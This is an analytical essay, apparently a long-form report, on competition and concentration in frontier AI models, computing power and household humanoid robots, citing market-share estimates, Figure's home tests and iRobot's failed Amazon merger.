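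The $3 billion figure is an illustration, but it is close to what past growth in spending implies. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on frontier models roughly tripled each year. Three more years at that rate would bring the cost to about $3.5 billion.

Rising training costs reduce the number of developers only if sales grow more slowly than costs. If customers pay developers $12 billion more than it costs to answer their requests, that surplus can fund four models that cost $3 billion each to train. If training costs then triple while the surplus only doubles, it can fund only two. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether sales or costs would grow faster. Sales have since grown faster for at least one leading developer. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve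 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

Chips, data and skilled people are also scarce. Researchers like to work where they can use a lot of computing power, so newcomers have to pay extra to attract them. Many websites no longer let developers collect their text. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. This favours companies with their own data, such as Google, which owns YouTube. Developers can partly make up for the shortage of data by generating it with models, but that takes still more computing power.

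A popular model also produces records of what its users ask and which answers they reject. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that this feedback does not necessarily make the leader unbeatable. Suppose a model improves by one step each time its data doubles. A developer with 10 million useful conversations needs another 10 million to improve by one step, while a leader with 80 million needs another 80 million. If the value of extra data falls quickly enough, the smaller developer can catch up. Gans's *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary of this research drafted by an AI model, identifies distribution as the more stubborn barrier. A company with a worse model can keep its customers if it has built the model into a service they already depend on.

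Vertical integration could have a similar effect, because a cloud company that trains its own models could charge competing developers more for computing power or make them wait for it. However, vertical integration can also lower prices.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, which competed fiercely and lost money for years until a few survivors could charge what they liked. Low prices today are therefore weak evidence against a monopoly later. The comparison is imperfect because people join a social network to be where their friends are, whereas a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up.

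### From one leader to several

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons by users, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still catch up.

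Prices fell too. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Developers cannot recover training costs at such prices, so some eventually have to leave the market. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai.

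In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none has a lead as large as OpenAI's in 2023. Epoch AI's record of the most capable models shows OpenAI ahead in December 2024, Google in March 2025 and OpenAI again that April. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 topped a different index. But all three companies are American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

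Prices are still under pressure, but not every firm still sells at close to cost. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out shares given to staff and some charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The 15 per cent margin is far above the 1 per cent in Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, but too low to suggest a monopoly.

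The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Cheaper models and more expensive chips suggest that competition among developers passes some of the gains to customers and some to the owners of data centres.

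### Why estimates of market share disagree

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a score above 1,800 means high concentration. The paper scores the use of frontier models at 1,149 and concludes that models are the least concentrated stage. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models. People who choose such a service want to switch between models, and the data exclude people who subscribe directly to ChatGPT.

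Other measures give very different results. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's market share at around 79 per cent in March 2026, Gemini's at 12 per cent and Claude's at under 1 per cent. OpenAI received about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models, according to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. The last two scores in the table are minimums because they count only the shares given here.

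| What the measure counts | Largest share | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Not given | About 490 | Akimitsu |
| Requests through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 | Akimitsu |
| Large companies' spending on models | 56% | At least 3,136 | a16z |
| Chatbots, March 2026 | 79% | At least 6,385 | Cohen and colleagues |

The chatbot score may matter most for household robots if people want their robot to use the assistant they already talk to. If robot makers choose the model, the market will more closely resemble OpenRouter's, because manufacturers can test several models and negotiate.

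Surveys of business customers disagree about which AI company is ahead. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use and that OpenAI had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent in two years, as heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports. A survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI far ahead. Each survey favours the company its publisher invested in, but both show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI, so neither supports the idea that the market is settling on one supplier.

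The market could still settle on two or three companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* interprets the a16z survey as evidence that an oligopoly is consolidating, and The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reports that those two companies receive nearly all AI start-up revenue. That figure excludes Google, their largest competitor, because it isn't a start-up.

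Many customers use more than one developer's models, which limits what any developer can charge. In the a16z survey, 78 per cent of companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44 per cent used Anthropic's, so at least 22 per cent used both. The economist Andrey Fradkin found in *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. Some new models took customers from competitors, while others mostly attracted new use. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices.

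Cohen and colleagues go further and reject the idea of an "AI war", because every major launch they tracked coincided with growth in the whole market. But the market is growing so fast that almost any launch would coincide with growth. Once most people who want a chatbot have one, developers may have to take customers from one another.

### How far open-weight models lag

Goldstein and Salib's claim that cheap followers hold down the leaders' prices depends partly on how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap has widened slightly from three months in October 2025, but it is shorter than it was in 2024. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, an open-weight model matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release.

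How far open-weight models lag behind frontier models depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven months for a test with questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The furniture test is closer to what a household robot needs, and the best score on it rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

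The true gap may be larger than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. When models improve quickly, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, a score that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

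How much a lag matters depends on the customer. A bank defending itself against hackers may need the best model available. A robot that sorts laundry probably doesn't, and its maker could save money by using an older model. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a powerful home computer matched frontier models within a year. If that continues, a household could run its robot's planning software without a data centre, provided the robot's maker allowed it.

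### Who owns computing power and who uses it

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Press reports give different figures because an earlier Epoch estimate showed a rise from about 60 per cent to two-thirds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

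If Google has 25 per cent and the other four split the remaining 46 per cent equally, the five add about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the smaller owners add little more. The total is well below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market. However, the index treats the owners as independent, and some of them also own parts of the developers that rent computing power from them.

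The companies that train the best models mostly use chips owned by others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Estimated use | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
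| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million chips. Epoch AI's best guess is that 16 million were running worldwide, so the five's share was 38 per cent. If chips take six months to install rather than three, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to about half. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because neither parent company says how it divides its chips. Much of the remaining computing power runs smaller developers' models or the systems that select what people see on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

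An AI developer that rents computing power depends on its supplier. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, could "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, so Microsoft has less power over it. Anthropic has even agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, in a deal that costs up to $15 billion a year.

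Suppliers of computing power can also come to depend on the AI developers that buy it. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would have to find new customers for a large part of what they had built. Few newcomers could commit to this much spending, so the contracts protect the leading developers as well as their suppliers.

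OpenAI and Anthropic could soon take a much larger share of the world's computing power. Suppose they use 20 per cent now and quadruple their use each year, while the world's supply triples. After *t* years their share would be:

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share would reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years and 80 per cent in about five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, because the supply of chips would limit such growth long before the five years were up. Still, it shows that the share frontier developers use, though small today, may not stay small in the 2030s.

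### The suppliers behind the data centres

Akimitsu finds that concentration rises sharply further up the supply chain. Three companies make all the fast memory that AI chips need (a concentration score of 4,174). TSMC in Taiwan does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor (8,100). Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips (10,000). China produces about 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips (9,804).

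A near-monopoly over a cheap ingredient hardly affects the price of the finished product, because the ingredient makes up so little of its cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost and its price doubled, the chip would cost 0.1 per cent more. But without gallium, the manufacturer could not make the chip at all. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu therefore sees these stages mainly as a danger to supply, and notes that countries could reduce it by building more refineries, since the raw material is common.

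ASML and TSMC don't fit the fear of oligarchy very well, because they sell to a few industrial customers and cannot lock in households. They do limit how powerful the AI companies can become, since even Google cannot expand faster than TSMC can package its chips. The governments of the countries where ASML and TSMC operate are more likely to benefit, because they can decide who gets the equipment.

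### Whether one developer could pull away

Korinek and Vipra share Forethought's worry that if AI speeds up AI research, its developer's rivals could become unable to catch up. They call this process an "intelligence feedback loop". If one company progressed twice as fast as another, its lead would grow by a year of ordinary progress every year. Open-weight models that now trail by four months would then fall further behind each year.

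The evidence from the two best-documented companies conflicts. METR, an independent AI evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

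In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's own index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report.

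If both measurements are right, Anthropic should pull away from Google over the next year or two. The measurements may not be comparable, though, since METR looked at well-specified tasks and Google used its own index. A speed-up from AI tools can also spread to competitors, who can buy access to a good coding model, hire people who know how to use it and copy methods that work.

Competitors cannot buy a model that its developer does not release. Public rankings mostly cover released models, so they could show a close race while one company was far ahead in private. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on capabilities. The pause could increase a private lead. The wait could slow that growth, but two weeks is a short delay.

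Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools, and Forethought's researchers have proposed something similar. This would help competitors keep up, but it conflicts with the safety reasons for withholding a model. A government could let vetted competitors use such a model under supervision, although it would then be deciding who may compete.

### What antitrust can do

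The most important American antitrust decision for AI so far came in the Google search case. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay phone makers and browser companies to feature its products. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department also appealed in February.

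The ruling addresses data and distribution, two of the barriers that Korinek and Vipra identify, but not computing power. Federal Trade Commission staff examined computing power in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue, certain consultation rights and access to sensitive information, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but they warned that such terms could make it harder to change supplier and could keep computing power and engineers from other developers.

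European authorities have more power to act before a company becomes dominant, but they too have been cautious. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft didn't control OpenAI. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. To count as a gatekeeper, a company normally has to meet size thresholds for three years, which Korinek and Vipra consider too slow for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers despite not meeting the usual thresholds. The next month it opened a case about Meta's rules for competing AI assistants on WhatsApp.

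The WhatsApp case is the closest to what a household might face. A robot maker that allowed only its own assistant on its machines would raise the same question, and regulators could settle it without breaking up any company.

Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated suppliers, because they are abroad or belong to a state. This is true of an American agency and Chinese gallium suppliers, but less convincing for ASML, which European authorities can investigate. However, ASML has no competitor for them to protect, and a court cannot create one. Export controls and subsidies for new factories can do more, but they also give governments a reason to favour particular companies.

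### Evidence that would move each side

There would be less reason to fear concentration if a new developer reached the frontier without money or chips from one of the five big owners. The same would be true if open-weight models stayed within a few months of the leading models on private tests, including comparisons with unreleased models.

People who trust competition would have reason to reconsider if prices for comparable models rose after a developer left the market, or if a cloud company gave a competing developer worse terms than its own AI division. A lag of more than a year would be strong evidence against their view, even if customers still used several developers' models. So would a merger between a leading developer and one of its cloud suppliers, because developers can now get better terms by making those suppliers compete.

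## Who makes household robots?

Two Chinese companies make about three-quarters of the world's humanoid robots, so this market is far more concentrated than the one for AI models. But hardly any of these robots work in homes. The household robots people own are mostly vacuum cleaners, which many companies compete to sell.

### Shipments of humanoid robots

Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. AgiBot, of Shanghai, had over 43 per cent of the market and Unitree, of Hangzhou, had 31 per cent. Three more Chinese companies followed: Galbot with about 5 per cent, UBTECH with 4.4 and Leju with 2.9.

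Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted only about 19,100 humanoids in the same six months, more than 97 per cent of them from Chinese makers, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Most of the gap is in the figures for the two leaders, AgiBot and Unitree. Smart Analytics Global counted 8,400 robots from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree, while Counterpoint counted 9,700 and more than 7,000. Research firms have to estimate these numbers, and they may disagree about what counts as a humanoid (some have wheels instead of legs) or when a robot counts as shipped. Omdia's count of Unitree's 2025 shipments also rose from 4,200 in a January report by CGTN (2026) to over 5,000 in Chan's *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (2026), published in June.

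The two firms nearly agree on market shares, which matter more for concentration. Counterpoint's five shares give this Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

43² + 31² + 5² + 4.4² + 2.9² ≈ 2,863

The remaining makers each had less than 2.9 per cent, so together they could add only about 40 points. The score is far above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, and also above the older threshold of 2,500. In February 2025, the Federal Trade Commission's new chairman kept in force the guidelines that set the 1,800 threshold.

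### Few of these robots work in homes

More than 60 per cent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Another 19 per cent served or guided customers, 13 per cent went to factories and 5 per cent to warehouses. That leaves less than 3 per cent, or at most about 660 robots, for all other uses, including household use.

Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70 per cent. This fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes shop guides and rented performers. IDC (2026) found that over 85 per cent of deployments in 2025 were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were in place worldwide last year but only a few thousand did any work (Nexithon Technologies, *The Humanoid Deployment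 Ledger*, 2026). His total is well above Omdia's 13,000 shipments, so it is a rough guess, but nobody's figures suggest that households buy many humanoids.

Robot vacuum cleaners sell in far larger numbers. IDC's figures for 2024 show about 20.6 million shipped worldwide. Roborock had 16.0 per cent of the market, iRobot 13.7, Ecovacs 13.5, Xiaomi 9.7 and Dreame 8.0. Those shares contribute about 780 points to the index, and the smaller makers could raise the total to at most about 1,100. By this measure, the market for the household robots people own is not highly concentrated. It is concentrated by country, though, since four of the five companies are Chinese, all but iRobot.

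### The makers that want to sell to households

| Maker | Robot | Output | Progress towards homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X | Neo | Factory sized for 10,000 in its first year | First customer deliveries planned by the end of 2026 |
| Figure | Figure 03 | Over 350 built, by its own count | Tests in 30 rented homes |
| Tesla | Optimus | A few hundred at most in 2025 | Aims for a price below $20,000 |
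| Sunday | Memo | Not published | Trial with families planned for late 2026 |
| Unitree | G1 and others | Over 7,000 in the first half of 2026 | Sells to consumers, but mostly to laboratories and schools |

1X has the most definite plans for household robots. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the company wants to make more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Its head, Bernt Børnich, said in *NEO Factory*, a 1X statement from April 2026, that the company would place more robots in its employees' homes and keep improving them until they were ready for the general public. Deliveries to customers had not begun in May, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*. heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company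 is aiming for the end of 2026.

A factory's capacity is a poor guide to sales. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, has a plant designed to make up to 10,000 robots a year. Nexithon Technologies reports that the company took in $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026.

Chinese makers also want to enter homes. UBTECH has a new brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home, but not for housework. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing whose robot can sort shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but a human cleaner comes with it. One customer found the robot rather inefficient and too big for a small house.

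### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

Most earlier demonstrations of household robots took place in rooms where the robot had practised. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure published a harder test of its new robot model, Helix 2.5. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, called doing work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics" (Adcock, 2026). The company had its robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 rented homes around San Francisco.

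Figure first trained the model on Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It then trained the model on each of the three chores with recordings made elsewhere, so the homes, toys, towels and bedding in the test were all new to it. For comparison, Figure trained a second set of models in the same way but without Index. The results below come from *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), published on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, which copied them from Figure's charts.

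| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and the duvet in place | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9 per cent, although 35 of 420 is 8.3 per cent. An attempt also counted as a failure if it ran out of time or a person had to step in for safety.

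The comparison is good evidence that the videos helped, because Figure changed nothing else. But the company ran the test itself, and a reporter who watched the footage thought the homes looked like 30 well-lit show flats, according to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 极客公园. The robot is also far too unreliable to work unsupervised. If the three results were independent, a household that asked for all three chores each day would get all of them done about one day in six (0.62 × 0.40 × 0.67 ≈ 0.17).

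Competitors made the same complaint. Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday, replied that useful work requires reliability as well as the ability to cope with new places and objects. Sunday reports success in 778 of 785 attempts to fold clothes, or 99.1 per cent. That is not directly comparable with Figure's 62 per cent, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. If each towel had the same independent chance of success, Figure's rate would be about 89 per cent per towel, which is still lower than Sunday's.

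Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing another humanoid, went further and said the figures proved that learning by imitation does not generalise. This is too strong, since the robot completed over half its tasks in places that were new to it. But it is unclear whether more of the same training would lower the failure rate enough for families to accept.

### Whether data from homes gives a lasting lead

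Data from real homes may not favour whichever firm has the most robots in them, because people can collect it too. Figure's recent progress came from people it pays to record themselves doing chores, using a phone app. According to 爱范儿, another Chinese technology site, the company had paid contributors $15 million and people in 108 countries had downloaded the app (*Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家*, 2026). Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contributed each week by October. They added about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. Ten thousand household robots would each have to work five hours a day to record as much.

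Any company with enough money can pay for such videos, so Figure's early start is a smaller advantage than a large fleet would be if only robots could collect the data. Other methods are even cheaper. *RDT2*, a research project on general-purpose robot models, collected over 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a portable hand-held device. Sunday has people wear gloves with sensors while they do housework. Figure was also not the first to send robots into unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) presented a model that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms it had not seen in training, 17 months before Helix 2.5.

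Some sources of data are harder to copy. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes collecting video in homes owned by Brookfield, a large property company, and training a model to navigate a room without robot demonstrations. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* puts the number of homes in the partnership at 100,000. An exclusive contract with a large landlord could keep competitors out of its homes, though there are many other landlords.

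Figure also found that its model's errors fell predictably each time it doubled the amount of video. It forecast the error for the largest amount from training runs on three smaller amounts, and missed by 0.54 per cent of the range of errors. These errors measured how well the model predicted the robot's next movement, so the forecast doesn't show how much video would raise success from 56 to 99 per cent. Because each further improvement takes twice as much data, late entrants may be able to catch up, as Gans argued about AI models.

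Robots in use record their own mistakes, which videos of people can't show. Suppose a robot does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, and engineers need to see it ten times to fix it. A fleet of 10,000 robots doing ten tasks a day each would provide those ten cases in about ten days, while a fleet of 100 would need almost three years. Early makers may therefore gain a lasting lead in safety and reliability, even if their competitors can also teach a robot to fold towels. That lead matters more if reliability is as important as Zhao suggests.

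Computing power could matter more than data. Fox reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to AI infrastructure and might spend more than $6 billion. A new company could find it harder to match that spending than to spend $15 million on videos.

### Cars or smartphones

No company dominates the world car market. Toyota, the largest maker, sells roughly one car in nine. Factories are expensive, but buyers want different kinds of cars, and drivers who change brand can still use the same roads and petrol. Many companies make smartphones too, but nearly all the phones depend on software from Apple or Google.

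If each maker trains its own model and no company's software becomes a standard, the market for household robots will resemble the car market, with room for perhaps a dozen competing makers, each with its own customers to look after. 1X already makes its own software and many of its own parts, and Figure designs both its robots and Helix, the AI model that controls them.

The household robot market will resemble the smartphone market if one AI model can control many different bodies. RDT2 can already run on different robot arms without being retrained for each one. A software company could then supply dozens of robot makers, and competition would push down the price of the bodies while the software company kept the profit. Cheap Chinese hardware, including some humanoids that cost less than $6,000 in China, makes this more likely. Market shares for robot bodies would then be a misleading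 measure of power.

The number of makers today is not enough to tell which comparison is right. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025, according to its industry ministry, but the government warned of a bubble, and many of these companies will probably fail or merge. A family will usually have only one humanoid, while business customers can protect themselves by dealing with several makers at once. The warehouse operator GXO, for example, has agreements with Agility and Reflex Robotics and has signed a letter of intent with Apptronik.

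### The fall of iRobot

iRobot, the American company that introduced the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, had most of the advantages that people expect to protect an early leader. It had sold tens of millions of robots, many of which mapped their owners' homes, and its brand name was almost a synonym for the product. Its revenue still fell from $1.56 billion in 2021 to $1.18 billion in 2022 as Chinese competitors offered better navigation, mopping and self-cleaning docks, often for less money.

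Amazon agreed in August 2022 to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion. The European Commission objected that Amazon could then hide or remove competing vacuum cleaners in its online shop, where many people buy them. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating. The companies abandoned the purchase in January 2024, before either authority had formally blocked it. Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee. iRobot cut about 31 per cent of its staff, and its co-founder Colin Angle stepped down as chief executive.

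While it waited for approval, iRobot had borrowed $200 million from the investment firm Carlyle. Its revenue fell to about $680 million in 2024, and American tariffs on goods from Vietnam, where it had many of its robots made, raised its costs in 2025. Its main manufacturer, Picea of Shenzhen, bought the debt. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and Picea took full ownership the following month, leaving the shareholders with nothing.

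Opponents of blocking the merger think regulators defeated their own purpose. They say officials worried about what Amazon might do to competitors, and so iRobot, an American pioneer, passed to its Chinese supplier. Angle called the outcome avoidable. Amazon could have paid for new products and absorbed the losses, so iRobot would probably have survived as an American company.

Supporters of the regulators reply that iRobot was already losing customers before anyone objected to the deal, and that competition law exists to protect consumers rather than a particular seller. They say Roborock, Ecovacs and Dreame sold better and cheaper vacuum cleaners, and the merger would have given Amazon, as owner of the largest online shop, a reason to make those products harder to find. They add that iRobot was still free to look for a buyer that didn't own a shop.

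Both sides have a point, since the merger would probably have saved iRobot and might also have harmed iRobot's competitors. Neither conclusion supports a general rule about mergers between robot makers and large technology firms. The case is much better evidence that an early lead can be lost, because millions of robots in homes and years of data did not protect iRobot from companies with a better product. However, a humanoid depends more on learned skills than a robot vacuum does, so its maker may get more value from the same kind of data.

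### Restrictions on Chinese robots

American buyers of humanoids may not see the kind of competition that defeated iRobot. According to TechRepublic, the Federal Communications Commission now generally refuses to approve new "advanced robotic devices" made abroad, and they need its approval before they can be imported or sold. Models that already have approval can stay on the market, and the commission can grant conditional exceptions. The Commerce Department also opened an investigation in September 2025 into whether robot imports threaten national security, a step that can lead to tariffs.

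The security argument for such rules is reasonable, because a humanoid has cameras, microphones and hands, and its maker can change its behaviour with an update. But the rules exclude most of the world's suppliers. Without Chinese makers, fewer than 600 of the 19,100 humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count would remain. If ten equal companies competed in a country and six had to leave, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index there would rise from 1,000 to 2,500.

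The loss will be small at first, since Chinese customers account for over 85 per cent of demand and few Americans want a humanoid yet. It could become large if this protection let American makers take over the US market and charge more than they could against foreign competitors. Andreessen's argument that regulation protects established firms applies well here, although some of the protected firms would be start-ups. Security standards for all robots, foreign and American, would restrict competition less, provided an independent laboratory could check the software.

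China also restricts trade, and has required export licences for certain rare-earth magnets since April 2025. Elon Musk said that month that the requirement had affected production of Optimus, which needs the magnets in its motors. American makers therefore still depend on Chinese suppliers, even though they face no Chinese competition in some of their market.

### Musk's "robot army"

Concentrated control within a company matters, as well as concentration in the market. If one person controls a large robot maker, that person decides what its robots may do, even in a competitive market.

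In October 2025 Musk asked Tesla's shareholders for a pay package worth up to $1 trillion in shares, which could raise his stake from 13 to nearly 29 per cent. He told investors that money was not the reason. *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025) reports that he asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army", and said he would not feel comfortable building it without that influence. He thought voting control in the mid-20s per cent would give him enough influence while still letting shareholders dismiss him if he went "insane".

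The effect of such a stake depends on how many other shareholders vote. Suppose owners of 75 per cent of the shares take part, including Musk. He would need about 40 per cent of the other votes to win if he held 13 per cent of the shares, but only a quarter of them if he held 25 per cent. Shareholders could still remove him if he had the larger stake, but they would need three-quarters of the votes other than his own.

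Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's share package on 6 November 2025, with more than 75 per cent of the votes cast in favour. Musk receives the shares in stages as Tesla reaches targets for its market value, profits and products. One target is delivering a million robots, so the package gives him more control as the robots become more numerous. Musk recognised that whoever controls a very large number of robots has an unusual kind of power, though his use of the word "army" doesn't show that he plans to use them as soldiers.

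Musk's companies cover more of the technology than those run by the head of any other robot maker. SpaceXAI, formed when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, trains the Grok models and owns data centres, the social network X and the Starlink satellites. Tesla makes the Optimus robots, which could take instructions from Grok and stay online through Starlink where there is no other connection. Musk links these businesses across separate firms, so any one company's market share would not show how vertically integrated they are. Tesla has shipped too few robots for this to amount to control over household robots yet.

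### Measuring the market as it grows

To measure whether the home market is concentrating, research firms would have to count the humanoids that households use every week and record who made each one and whose software it runs. Shipments of dancing robots and laboratory machines are not a measure of the home market. There would be strong evidence of concentration if the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for either robot bodies or software stayed above 1,800 for several years after sales reached the hundreds of thousands.

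An independent version of Figure's test could settle the argument about data. Testers would take robots from several makers into the same unfamiliar homes each year and compare their success with the number of robots each maker had in use. If newcomers using bought videos kept matching the makers with the largest fleets, early sales would not give a lasting lead. If the newcomers fell further behind every year, especially on rare and dangerous mistakes, there would be much stronger reason to fear a few permanent winners. Smart Analytics Global doesn't expect a mass market for household humanoids within five years, so the first useful results may not come until the 2030s.

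## Can a household leave its robot's maker?

A family that can choose among a dozen robot makers may still find it hard to leave the one it chose. The robot may need its maker's servers, staff and spare parts for as long as the family uses it. Replacing a robot vacuum usually costs a few hundred dollars and takes an evening of setup. A humanoid that cost as much as a car and has learned a family's routines would be much harder to replace.

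### What ties a robot to its maker

A maker can keep control over a robot in several ways after selling it.

| Tie | What the maker can change | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Abilities and safety limits | Software version, faults | Security fixes and new abilities |
| Cloud processing | The AI model that plans tasks | Requests, sound and pictures sent to the server | Any task that needs the server |
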